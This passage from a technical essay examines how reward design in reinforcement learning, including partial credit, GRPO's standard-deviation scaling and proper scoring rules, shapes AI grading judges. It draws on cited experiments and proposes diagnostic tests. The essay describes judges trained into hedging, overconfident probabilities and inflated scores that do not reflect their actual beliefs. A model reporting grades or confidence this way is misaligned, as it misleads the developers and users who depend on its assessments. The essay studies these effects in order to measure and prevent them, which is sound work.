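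Here training does not lead to the highest average reward. An honest judge earns 0 on average, while one that reported (0.325, 0.25, 0.20, 0.125, 0.10) on the doubtful dose would earn 0.034. But at that flatter report, grade 1 earns +0.125 and grade 5 earns −0.10, so training raises the probability of grade 1 and lowers that of grade 5, and the judge moves back to its belief. This happens because training treats each reward as a fixed number and ignores that changing q also changes the reward. A developer who looked only for the report with the highest expected reward would wrongly conclude that this reward encourages vagueness.

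Gan and colleagues compared this training with ordinary supervised training on cross-entropy plus the Brier score. The first 200 of the 1,000 steps were supervised and shared by both versions. Accuracy on 10,027 test questions was 71.7% with the reward and 72.0% without it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.076 with the reward and 0.093 without it, and the run with the reward had the smaller gap in all three pairs of runs.

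The model trained with the reward did worse than the supervised model on questions from which the deciding evidence was missing. It gave a confident answer to 21.6% of them, compared with 17.5% for the supervised model. It was also slightly worse at giving these questions a lower confidence than similar questions with the evidence intact. Averaging probabilities affected calibration more than the choice of training signal did. The model processes each question eight times and gives probabilities after each pass. Averaging the supervised model's eight sets of probabilities reduced its calibration gap to 0.044.

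A judge with a five-point scale could use this reward if it gives its grade directly. If it reasons first, the reward would make the probability honest only given that reasoning, so one sample from the judge would still not show how much the grade varies between lines of reasoning.

### Groups with equal rewards

As shown earlier, a judge trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. The main practical reason to use partial credit is that it makes such groups rarer.

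Partial credit can't help once the judge always gives the same grade, because any reward based on the grade alone is then equal across the group. If the judge reports 1 with probability 0.975, as in the example with β = 0.04, about 82% of groups of eight contain only 1s. The judge rarely samples the grades that could correct it, so it may keep giving a wrong grade for a long time even though another grade would earn more reward.

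GRPO measures each output only against its own group, so it can also reinforce a wrong grade. If the label is 1 and two of eight outputs report 2 while six report 3, half credit for near misses gives each 2 an advantage of +1.73. An exact match would get the same advantage in a group with two exact matches and six near misses. A penalty that keeps growing with distance can even reinforce a 2 when the label is 5, if the other outputs all reported 1.

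A developer could prevent this by setting a minimum for the average, so that outputs below a certain quality never count as good. But subtracting a different baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the output being scored, so over many items the judge would still move toward the same grade. If half credit makes 2 the best response to the doubtful dose, for example, changing the baseline won't make 1 the best response instead. The minimum is more likely to matter in short training runs where the judge seldom samples the correct grade.

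### Dividing by the spread can undo the choice of reward

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With two outputs per group, this keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

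The same thing happens in larger groups if they contain only two different reports. The sizes of the advantages then depend on how many outputs gave each report, but not on how far apart the rewards are. Over many items, training favours the report that earns the higher reward more often, even if the other has a much higher average reward.

This can stop the fixed-risk reward from catching dangerous answers, which is the purpose the clinic chose it for. Under that reward, a report of 1 earns 3 points more than a report of 2 when the label is 1, and 1 point less otherwise. The table shows the advantage of a report of 1 on the doubtful dose, in a group with equal numbers of 1s and 2s.

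| | Label is 1 (45%) | Any other label (55%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dividing | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.40 |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | −0.10 |

The developer decided that overscoring was three times as bad as underscoring. Without the division, the judge learns to report 1 and the clinic withholds the answer. The division removes the effect of the developer's decision, so the judge drifts toward 2 and the clinic releases the answer.

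Reinforcement learning can also pull a judge away from the report that the squared penalty favors. For the proof with a 60% chance of deserving a 1 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, the whole-number report with the lowest expected penalty is 3. But a report of 1 scores better than a report of 3 on 60% of items, so a judge that samples only these two grades drifts toward 1.

When a group contains two different grades, training in effect favors the one that earns more on more of the labels. If the reward keeps falling with distance from the label, that is the grade nearer to more of the labels, and no other grade beats the median on this count. The linear penalty is therefore safer under this kind of training than a squared or fixed-risk penalty, because its best response is already the median.

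The effect is harder to predict when a group contains more than two reports. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* examines a reward with a diversity bonus that should keep two answers in use. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the answers' predicted shares by up to 0.19, and the change did not rise or fall steadily with group size. In trained models with 9 billion parameters, the shares ended within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight.

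### Proper scores can produce overconfidence

Dividing by the standard deviation is especially harmful to stated probabilities because an exaggerated probability often scores higher than an honest one. Suppose a judge correctly believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being safe. Under the logarithmic score, saying 80% instead earns 0.13 more when the answer is safe and 0.41 less when it isn't. Saying 70% therefore scores about 0.03 higher on average, but saying 80% scores higher 70% of the time. If some outputs in a group say 70% and the rest say 80%, dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between the gain and the loss, so training favours 80%. For the same reason, it then favours 90% over 80%.

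Bereket and Leskovec (2025) report this drift in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first trained a minimal model on 10,000 invented yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true probability of "yes". The model could output any whole percentage from 1% to 99%, and the reward was the logarithmic score. With standard GRPO, it learned to output 99% for every category whose true probability was above 50% and 1% for every category below.

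They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the results of biological experiments. The model had to state the probability that turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes.

| Average gap between stated and observed frequency | Invented questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |

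Accuracy was 75% with both methods on the invented questions, and 67% and 68% on the experiments, so a developer who checked only whether the more probable answer was right would have missed the problem. Two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation also gave well-calibrated probabilities, which supports the view that the division caused the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages under the Brier score and found the same bias, though they did not train a model with that reward.

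For more than two outcomes, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a more general result. In large groups, the division makes each small update act as if the judge's belief were proportional to

p(y) / (s(y) + ε),

where s(y) is the standard deviation of the rewards that the judge's current reports would earn if the label were y, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. A label that makes the rewards vary widely therefore counts for less. Depending on the current reports, this can make the distribution sharper or flatter, or move probability between outcomes.

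This could affect a judge of ordered grades rewarded with the ranked probability score. Earlier, the honest report on the doubtful dose competed with a false one that moved 10 percentage points from grade 1 to grade 2. The honest report earned 0.12 more when the label was 1 and 0.08 less otherwise. If half the outputs give the honest report and half give the false one, the formula turns the belief (0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0) into about (0.35, 0.35, 0.24, 0.06, 0), which favours the false report.

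The first step makes the judge look less certain, but the drift may continue. When the competing reports differ at only one boundary between grades, the lower figure for "the label is 1" wins 55% of the time, whatever the two figures are, so training pushes that figure toward zero. At the next boundary, "the label is 1 or 2" has a probability of 0.75, so the higher figure usually wins. If outputs continued to differ at one boundary at a time, training with a strictly proper score would eventually lead the judge to falsely report certainty in grade 2, its median.

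Ye and colleagues tested the division on a language model that searches the news and forecasts events, some with more than two possible outcomes. They trained it with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score, each with and without the division. Whichever score they used for training, the division made both scores worse, while accuracy stayed about the same. The model's probabilities had become too extreme. Together with the results on yes-or-no questions, this is good evidence that a developer who wants honest probabilities should remove the division. Subtracting the group average is harmless, since it only makes the average update slightly smaller.

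A proper reward can also change the judge's belief by teaching it to use its evidence better. Ye and colleagues tested this by having the original and trained models forecast from the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Replacing the original model's articles with those the trained model had found gave a much smaller improvement, between 0.011 and 0.016. But the trained model was already better by 0.035 when neither model had any articles, so more than half of its advantage with the same articles could have come from better default probabilities, much as a grading judge can improve by learning the base rates.

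### When the reward signal is mostly noise

Reward scaling can also lower accuracy. Laya is an open model that gives a probability for each option in a list. It is trained with cross-entropy and a reward that combines the logarithmic and spherical scores, plus the ranked probability score for ordered scales. For each question, training adds random noise to the model's outputs four times, scores the four resulting sets of probabilities, and moves the model toward those that scored above average.

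Deka found that the recipe's scaling gives this noisy signal too much weight. The added noise falls during training, so the differences between rewards shrink. The recipe then divides by their standard deviation across the training batch, which enlarges the signal again. In measurements on fixed models, the reward term was 3.6 to 3.8 times its correct size at the initial noise level and 14 to 15 times at the final level. The ratio of its influence to that of cross-entropy grew from about 5 to about 20, when the correct ratio was 1.3.

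The reward term still pointed in nearly the right direction when Deka averaged many estimates. But each estimate contained more noise than signal, and the training limited the total length of every step, so the enlarged reward term left little of it for cross-entropy. This problem differs from the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found, because the recipe divides the whole batch by one number and so doesn't weight labels differently.

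Deka trained two kinds of model with each method. The scores below are accuracies rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Training method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| The Laya recipe | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| Leave-one-out, without the division | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Proper scores, trained directly | 68.5 | 70.7 |

The leave-one-out method compares each reward with the average of the other three and doesn't divide the difference. It recovered 2.5 of the 3.0 points the first model had lost and 1.5 of the 2.5 the second had lost. Deka changed the baseline and removed the division at the same time, but the recipe's original baseline only makes the reward term a quarter smaller, so the division is the more likely cause of the loss. The extra proper scores did not make up for the lost accuracy with clearly better calibration.

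The last row of the table shows that a developer may not need reinforcement learning. If the label is known and the judge gives its probabilities directly, the developer can calculate how a small change in each probability would change the score and use the result to train the judge. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a model that routes court documents, on the grounds that it reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the developer cannot make the same calculation through a sampled sequence of words.

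### Scores that move toward the ends of the scale

As noted earlier, learning from people's preferences between pairs of responses can push a judge's scores toward the ends of the scale. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, use such preferences to train a judge that scores each response separately. It samples several scores for the preferred response and several for the rejected one. One version of their reward gives a score s for the preferred response the average of

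1 / (1 + exp(t − s))

over the scores t of the rejected response. A higher s always earns more, and a lower t earns more in the same way, so training pushes the two sets of scores apart.

Under this formula, the incentive to raise the preferred response's score should weaken as its lead over the rejected response grows. If every score for the rejected response is 1, raising the preferred response's score from 1 to 2 earns an extra 0.23, but raising it from 4 to 5 earns only 0.03. However, Song and colleagues normalise the rewards within each group. A group divided equally between 4s and 5s then gets the same advantages as one divided equally between 1s and 2s, so the push toward 5 doesn't weaken. The scores of rejected responses face the same pressure toward 1, and the result is a feedback loop toward extreme scores.

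Another version of the reward counts how many of the rejected response's scores each preferred score beats. Once every preferred score is higher than every rejected one, all the rewards are equal and training stops pushing the scores further apart. This version therefore better suits a developer who wants to limit exaggeration, though it still doesn't reward the judge for matching a reference label.

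Extreme scores may do little harm when users only need to rank responses. On three ranking benchmarks, Song and colleagues' judges performed better on average than earlier judges that score responses separately. But a 5 from such a judge predicts that people will prefer the response to the usual alternatives. A clinic that reads the 5 as a grade on its own rubric could release a mediocre medical answer that scored a 5 because most of the alternatives were worse.

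## Results from judges trained under different rewards

A few teams have trained the same model on the same data with different rewards and compared the resulting judges. Some of their results match the effects calculated above. But the teams wanted judges that agree with people, so they measured agreement, which can rise even when a judge hedges more.

### Half credit and the order of two replies

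Whitehouse and colleagues came closest to a direct test of partial credit. They used four versions of their reward to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 4,700 pairs of replies. Each judge then graded both replies in about 1,770 test pairs. Macro-F1 measures how well the grades match the labels. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two grades imply the right outcome (a win for either reply or a tie).

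| Reward | Macro-F1 | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 35.46% | 57.13% |
| Exact match | 37.11% | 58.27% |
| Exact match and half credit | 37.30% | 51.47% |
| Exact match and ordering bonus | 37.05% | 60.48% |
| All three | 39.44% | 60.02% |

Adding half credit to exact match left macro-F1 almost unchanged but cut preference accuracy by 6.8 points, to well below the untrained model's. The choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the drop, since the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1.2 points. Differences between training runs are a bigger worry, because the team does not report how many times it trained each judge.

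Ties are a likely explanation. When the judge is unsure, half credit draws its grade toward the middle of the scale or the most common grade, so it gives two different replies the same grade more often. In the earlier example with base rates, at L = 0.25, a judge that maximizes the exact-match reward gets the right outcome for 42.9% of pairs of unrelated items. A judge that maximizes half credit gives every item a 4, so it is right only on the 27.5% of pairs whose labels tie.

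This explanation is an inference, because Whitehouse and colleagues don't give tie rates for the four judges. Hedging as severe as in the example would have lowered macro-F1 too, which counts against the explanation. Half credit may have made the judge hedge on some replies while helping it learn to grade others, since it leaves fewer groups of outputs with equal rewards.

The team reports tie rates for a larger judge, trained from Llama 4 Scout with the shaped reward. It compared a chatbot's replies from before and after the chatbot's further training, and gave equal grades to 27.0% of the pairs. Two judges not trained with the shaped reward, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, tied 6.7% and 10.8% of pairs. In the ten languages that people also rated, the trained judge tied 20.7% of pairs and the human raters tied 9.1%. These figures fit the explanation, but Llama 4 Scout may have tied often before its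 training. Exact ties would also be rarer in the human figures if they average several people's grades.

With the ordering bonus in place, half credit barely lowered preference accuracy and raised macro-F1 by 2.4 points. A judge that grades one reply at a time cannot earn this bonus. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge, its macro-F1 rose from 23.1% to 28.9%, but its preference accuracy fell from 40.5% to 39.9%. A developer who wants half credit should therefore probably combine it with a reward for the right order. However, a grade can then depend on the other reply in the pair, as shown earlier, and this would not show up in either macro-F1 or preference accuracy.

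Hedging should be worst where the judge has the least evidence, and the results for one type of question weakly support this. These prompts tested knowledge of local facts, which a small model often lacks. After training with all three terms, the judge still matched 33.0% of the labels on them, but its macro-F1 fell from 22.6% to 20.6% and its preference accuracy from 42.9% to 38.9%, as one would expect if it had fallen back on common grades. However, the test had only about 370 such pairs, and a judge trained on this type of question alone did not show the same decline, with a macro-F1 of 23.1% and a preference accuracy of 42.1%.

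### Rewarding the judge's mean instead of its chosen grade

Half credit distinguishes more outputs than exact match does, but two outputs that choose the same grade still earn the same reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, avoided this by basing the reward on the judge's probabilities. After the judge has written its reasoning, their method reads the probability q(k) of each digit k in the place where the grade goes. It then calculates the mean, m = Σ k q(k), and the reward is

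−(m − y)² + log q(y),

where y is the label. Training uses this reward in two ways. It makes lines of reasoning with high rewards more likely, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It also adjusts the digit probabilities directly, which is possible because the label is known.

The squared error alone would elicit only the mean. A judge evenly split between 1 and 5 would lose nothing by putting all its probability on 3. The logarithmic term is strictly proper, so only the honest distribution optimizes it in expectation. The honest distribution also minimizes the expected squared error, so it is the best response to the whole reward for any given line of reasoning.

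The main comparison started from a Mistral 7B judge that had already had supervised training. The team trained on about 100,000 graded responses and tested on four benchmarks. The table gives the average Pearson correlation, multiplied by 100. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight-line relationship with the labels.

| Training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised start | 63.2 |
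| Exact match | 64.1 |
| Squared error of the chosen grade | 63.4 |
| Squared error of the mean | 66.0 |
| Squared error of the mean, plus the logarithmic term | 67.9 |

Replacing exact match with a squared penalty on the chosen grade did not help. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because many outputs already choose the right grade. Suppose the label is 5, and one output gives grade 5 a probability of 90% while another gives it 80%, with the rest on 4. Both choose 5, so they earn the same reward. But their mean grades are 4.9 and 4.8, so a squared penalty on the mean is 0.01 for the first and 0.04 for the second, and training can favour the reasoning that led to the first.

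The paper's other experiments partly support this account. Without the direct adjustment of the digit probabilities, the correlation was still 67.3, so most of the gain came from a more informative reward for the reasoning. But the paper's own example uses groups in which every output chose the right grade, and in runs with eight outputs per item, leaving out those groups raised the correlation from 65.6 to 67.2. The benefit therefore seems to come from finer distinctions within groups that also contain wrong grades. The method also needs enough outputs to compare, since with four per item the correlation was only 63.7.

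Under the new reward, the judge's skill carried over better to unfamiliar items. The experiment shows this more clearly than it shows that a reward for the mean elicits better means. On the separate benchmark drawn from the same source as the training data, the supervised judge scored 93.9, the exact-match judge 93.7 and the judge with the full new reward 93.2. The whole gain came from the other three benchmarks. On MT Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the judge with the new reward scored 59.3 and the exact-match judge 52.9. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. If the reward had mainly changed which summary the judge reports, the gain should have appeared on familiar items too, so these results don't fit well with reading the table as evidence of better means.

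The test also favors the new reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that no report has a higher expected Pearson correlation with the labels than the mean of the judge's belief, and they scored all the trained judges in the table by the means of their digit probabilities. An exact-match reward trains a judge to report its mode, so the share of labels matched would be a fairer test of that judge. Because correlation uses only the mean, it cannot show whether the rest of the distribution is honest. Averaging the means from ten lines of reasoning raised the correlation only from 67.9 to 68.1, so the judge reached much the same mean each time, which could reflect either good evidence or false certainty.

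### Tolerance, order and gap rewards for image quality

Li and colleagues varied the tolerance in the reward for their image judge, Q-Insight. They trained each version on about 7,000 images from the KonIQ dataset and tested it on held-out KonIQ images and six other datasets.

| Tolerance | Pearson correlation on KonIQ | Average over all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.918 | 0.797 |
| 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.807 |
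| 0.30 | 0.932 | 0.805 |
| 0.35 | 0.933 | 0.806 |
| 0.40 | 0.930 | 0.796 |
| 0.50 | 0.928 | 0.808 |

The averages show no trend, and Li and colleagues conclude that the tolerance needs no careful tuning. That is reasonable for a developer who cares only about correlation. A second training task, in which the model identified distortions such as blur and noise, made more difference, raising the average from 0.765 to 0.806.

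The result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a wider tolerance moved the best rating by almost a whole point, because that judge's belief had two separate parts. When the label is an average of many people's ratings, most beliefs probably have a single, fairly symmetric peak, and the best response is then the same for every tolerance. On the few images where the best responses differ, the ratings could change a lot with little effect on the overall correlation.

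Wu and colleagues compared Q-Insight with their own judge, VisualQuality-R1, which is rewarded for scoring pairs of images in the right order. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on the same dataset of artificially distorted images. On eight other datasets, the average Pearson correlation was 0.814 with the order reward and 0.803 with Q-Insight's tolerance reward. The model averaged 0.752 before training, so either reward produced most of the improvement. Replacing VisualQuality-R1's continuous reward with a right-or-wrong one lowered its correlation only to 0.809.

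The difference grew when the team added a second training dataset with a different rating scale. The order-trained judge improved to 0.831, while Q-Insight fell to 0.793, even though the team had converted both scales to run from 1 to 5. A linear conversion can't ensure that a 3 means the same quality in both datasets. A reward for order avoids this problem as long as it only compares images from the same dataset.

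Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA*, added a third option, which rewards the judge for matching the gap between people's ratings of two images. If the judge's scores differ by Δs and people's average ratings differ by Δμ, the reward is exp(−½(Δs − Δμ)²), averaged over the other images in a group. They trained three models on KonIQ and tested them on six datasets. Each cell gives the average Pearson correlation, then the average rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores.

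| Reward | 2B model | 4B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.696 / 0.690 | 0.770 / 0.745 | 0.750 / 0.714 |
| Tolerance | 0.817 / 0.805 | 0.801 / 0.784 | 0.801 / 0.790 |
| Order | 0.776 / 0.792 | 0.791 / 0.787 | 0.743 / 0.784 |
| Gap | 0.831 / 0.810 | 0.823 / 0.807 | 0.815 / 0.797 |

The gap reward did best with every model. But the tolerance reward had a higher Pearson correlation than the order reward each time, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. The two studies used different training data, and Li, Lin and colleagues ran each comparison with a single random seed, so small differences between these rewards are not yet reliable. The choice of training tasks may matter more here too. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge, which was also trained to identify distortions, averaged 0.859 on the same six datasets, though it had more training images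 as well.

The order reward's results for the 7B model fit the theory. Training raised the rank correlation from 0.714 to 0.784 but slightly lowered the Pearson correlation. A reward for order doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so a judge can learn to rank images better while the spacing of its scores gets worse.

Two examples that Li, Lin and colleagues chose illustrate the other two rewards. People gave a pair of photographs average ratings of 3.75 and 3.35, and the tolerance-trained judge gave both 3.67. Each rating is within 0.35 of people's average, so both would earn full credit under Q-Insight's usual tolerance despite the tie. The gap-trained judge gave them 4.00 and 3.60, matching the gap between people's ratings exactly. For a second pair, from a dataset unlike the training data, people's averages were 2.96 and 2.32. The gap-trained judge gave 4.10 and 3.50, so its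 gap was nearly right but both ratings were more than a point too high.

The gap reward permits this because it ignores the judge's average error. If eᵢ is the error on image i and ē is the average error over N images, then

Σ eᵢ² = Σ (eᵢ − ē)² + N ē².

Adding the same amount to every score changes only the last term, which affects neither the gap reward nor the Pearson correlation. Li, Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage, because datasets differ in how generous their raters are. They are right if users only want to compare images, but a user who rejects every image rated below 3 would accept both images in the second pair.

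### Rewarding the winner and the scores

Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge of paired answers needs a reward for its scores as well as for choosing the right winner. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that GPT-4 had scored, with and without the reward terms for accurate scores and wide gaps between scores. They then tested the judge on about 1,000 pairs from PandaLM, a benchmark with human verdicts of win, loss or tie. Removing the two terms lowered its F1 from 75.05 to 70.36.

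This result is surprising if one considers only best responses. The remaining content reward depends on the order of the two scores, which is all the test measures, so by that reasoning the other terms could only have made training less focused on the order. They may have helped as partial credit does, by giving different rewards to outputs with the same winner.

The fall in F1 probably exaggerates the effect, though. F1 here seems to weight wins, losses and ties equally, but only about 10% of the pairs are ties. Leaving out the ties raised the full judge's F1 to 83.47. Chen and colleagues also trained a version with a bonus for longer reasoning. It agreed with the human verdict on 78.28% of pairs, the same as the full judge, but its F1 was only 71.34, so F1 can change by almost four points while the number of correct verdicts stays the same. Removing the two score terms lowered agreement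 by 2.5 points, or about 25 pairs, which is a modest effect given that the standard error of each figure is about 1.3 points.

F1 also doesn't measure the exaggeration that the gap bonus encourages, because a judge that scores two answers 9 and 2 gets the same F1 as one that scores them 6 and 5.

### Common measures can favour a hedge

The table uses the base-rate example to compare an honest judge and a hedging one with the same evidence at L = 0.25. At this value, half credit leads the judge to give every item a 4.

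| Measure | Honest mode | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched exactly | 45.7% | 40.0% |
| Reports within one grade of the label | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Average error in grades | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Pairs with the right outcome | 42.9% | 27.5% |

The judge that ignores everything it reads scores better on the two middle measures. A report of 4 is within one grade of any label from 3 to 5, and 85% of the labels fall in that range. Half credit is the average of the exact-match rate and the within-one rate, so a developer who trains with half credit and then tests with within-one agreement is partly testing the judge on the reward it was trained with.

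Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can be high even when a judge often misses the exact label. Whitehouse and colleagues describe their best judge's agreement as comparable to that of the human annotators, with an alpha of 0.90 compared with 0.84. But the judge matched only 51% of the labels. An untrained Qwen3-4B that graded one reply at a time had an alpha of 0.81 and matched 35%. Versions of alpha for ordered scales count near misses as partial agreement, which may explain the high figures. Pooling the judge's grades with the annotators' when calculating alpha would also raise it.

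Correlation has the opposite weakness, because compressing the scale doesn't change it. Suppose one judge in the base-rate example reports the grade its evidence indicates, from 1 to 5, and another reports the mean of its belief, which ranges only from about 3.0 to 4.0. One set of reports is a linear function of the other, so both have a Pearson correlation of exactly 0.25 with the labels. If the directive asks for the mean, only the second judge is honest. Their root mean squared errors differ, at 1.07 for the mean and 1.35 for the indicated grade.

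### Measurements that would reveal each failure

A developer can check for hedging by grouping the items in an ordinary test set by the grade the judge gave them. If the judge honestly reports its mode and its beliefs match the true frequencies, the most common label among the items it graded 2 must be 2, because 2 was at least as probable as any other grade on each of those items and therefore on average across them. If it reports its median, at least half of the labels in that group must be 2 or lower, and fewer than half can be 1. If it reports its mean, the labels in each group must average to the reported grade, apart from rounding.

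Suppose 100 answers look like the one with the doubtful dose and the judge gives them all a 2. About 45 have a label of 1 and 30 have a label of 2, so the most common label is 1 and the judge fails the test for the mode. It passes the test for the median, which is 2. A judge may fail a test because its beliefs are wrong, even if the reward didn't cause hedging. A judge that hedges on some items can still pass if they are grouped with many clear ones. Restricting the test to items on which the untrained model's answers varied would make hedging easier to detect.

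To check for the loss of end grades, the developer can count how often the judge gives a 1 to items labelled 1 and a 5 to items labelled 5. Even an honest judge will rarely use these grades if its evidence is weak, so it helps to compare the counts with those of a judge trained from the same model on exact match. If half credit caused the loss, most of the missing 1s should have become 2s, on items where the judge was unsure.

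The relevant measure of ties is how often the judge gives equal grades to two items with different labels. Measuring this would also test the explanation for the drop in preference accuracy in the *MENLO* experiment. If the explanation is right, most of the additional mistakes should be ties rather than pairs in which the judge preferred the wrong reply.

Comparing the histogram of reports with the histogram of labels can reveal score collapse, but an honest judge with weak evidence would also produce a histogram that differs from that of the labels. The developer therefore needs the same comparison for the model before training. If the histogram of reports narrows during training and the judge matches fewer labels, the reward has probably made the judge worse. If the judge matches more labels, it may have learned the base rates.

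Stated probabilities are easier to check on items that many people have rated. One label can't show whether 45% was a good probability for a 1, but the share of raters who gave a 1 is much more informative. The judge's probabilities don't have to match this share on every item, because an honest judge with weak evidence will be less certain than someone who knows how the raters voted. The developer should instead collect all the items where the judge assigned a probability near 45% to a 1, and check that about 45% of those items' ratings are 1s. Whitehouse and colleagues released a suitable dataset with about a dozen annotations per pair of replies, and Li, Lin and colleagues used others that record how much raters disagreed about each image.

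With many ratings, a developer can also test a judge that reports only a grade. The prompt could state that 20 people have rated an answer, and that nine gave it a 1, six a 2, four a 3 and one a 4. It would then ask which grade another such rater is most likely to give. These frequencies match the probabilities for the doubtful dose, so the honest answer is 1, and a 2 would suggest that training with half credit had taught the judge to hedge. The developer should give the untrained model the same prompt, because a judge that has never seen such figures in training may misread or ignore them.
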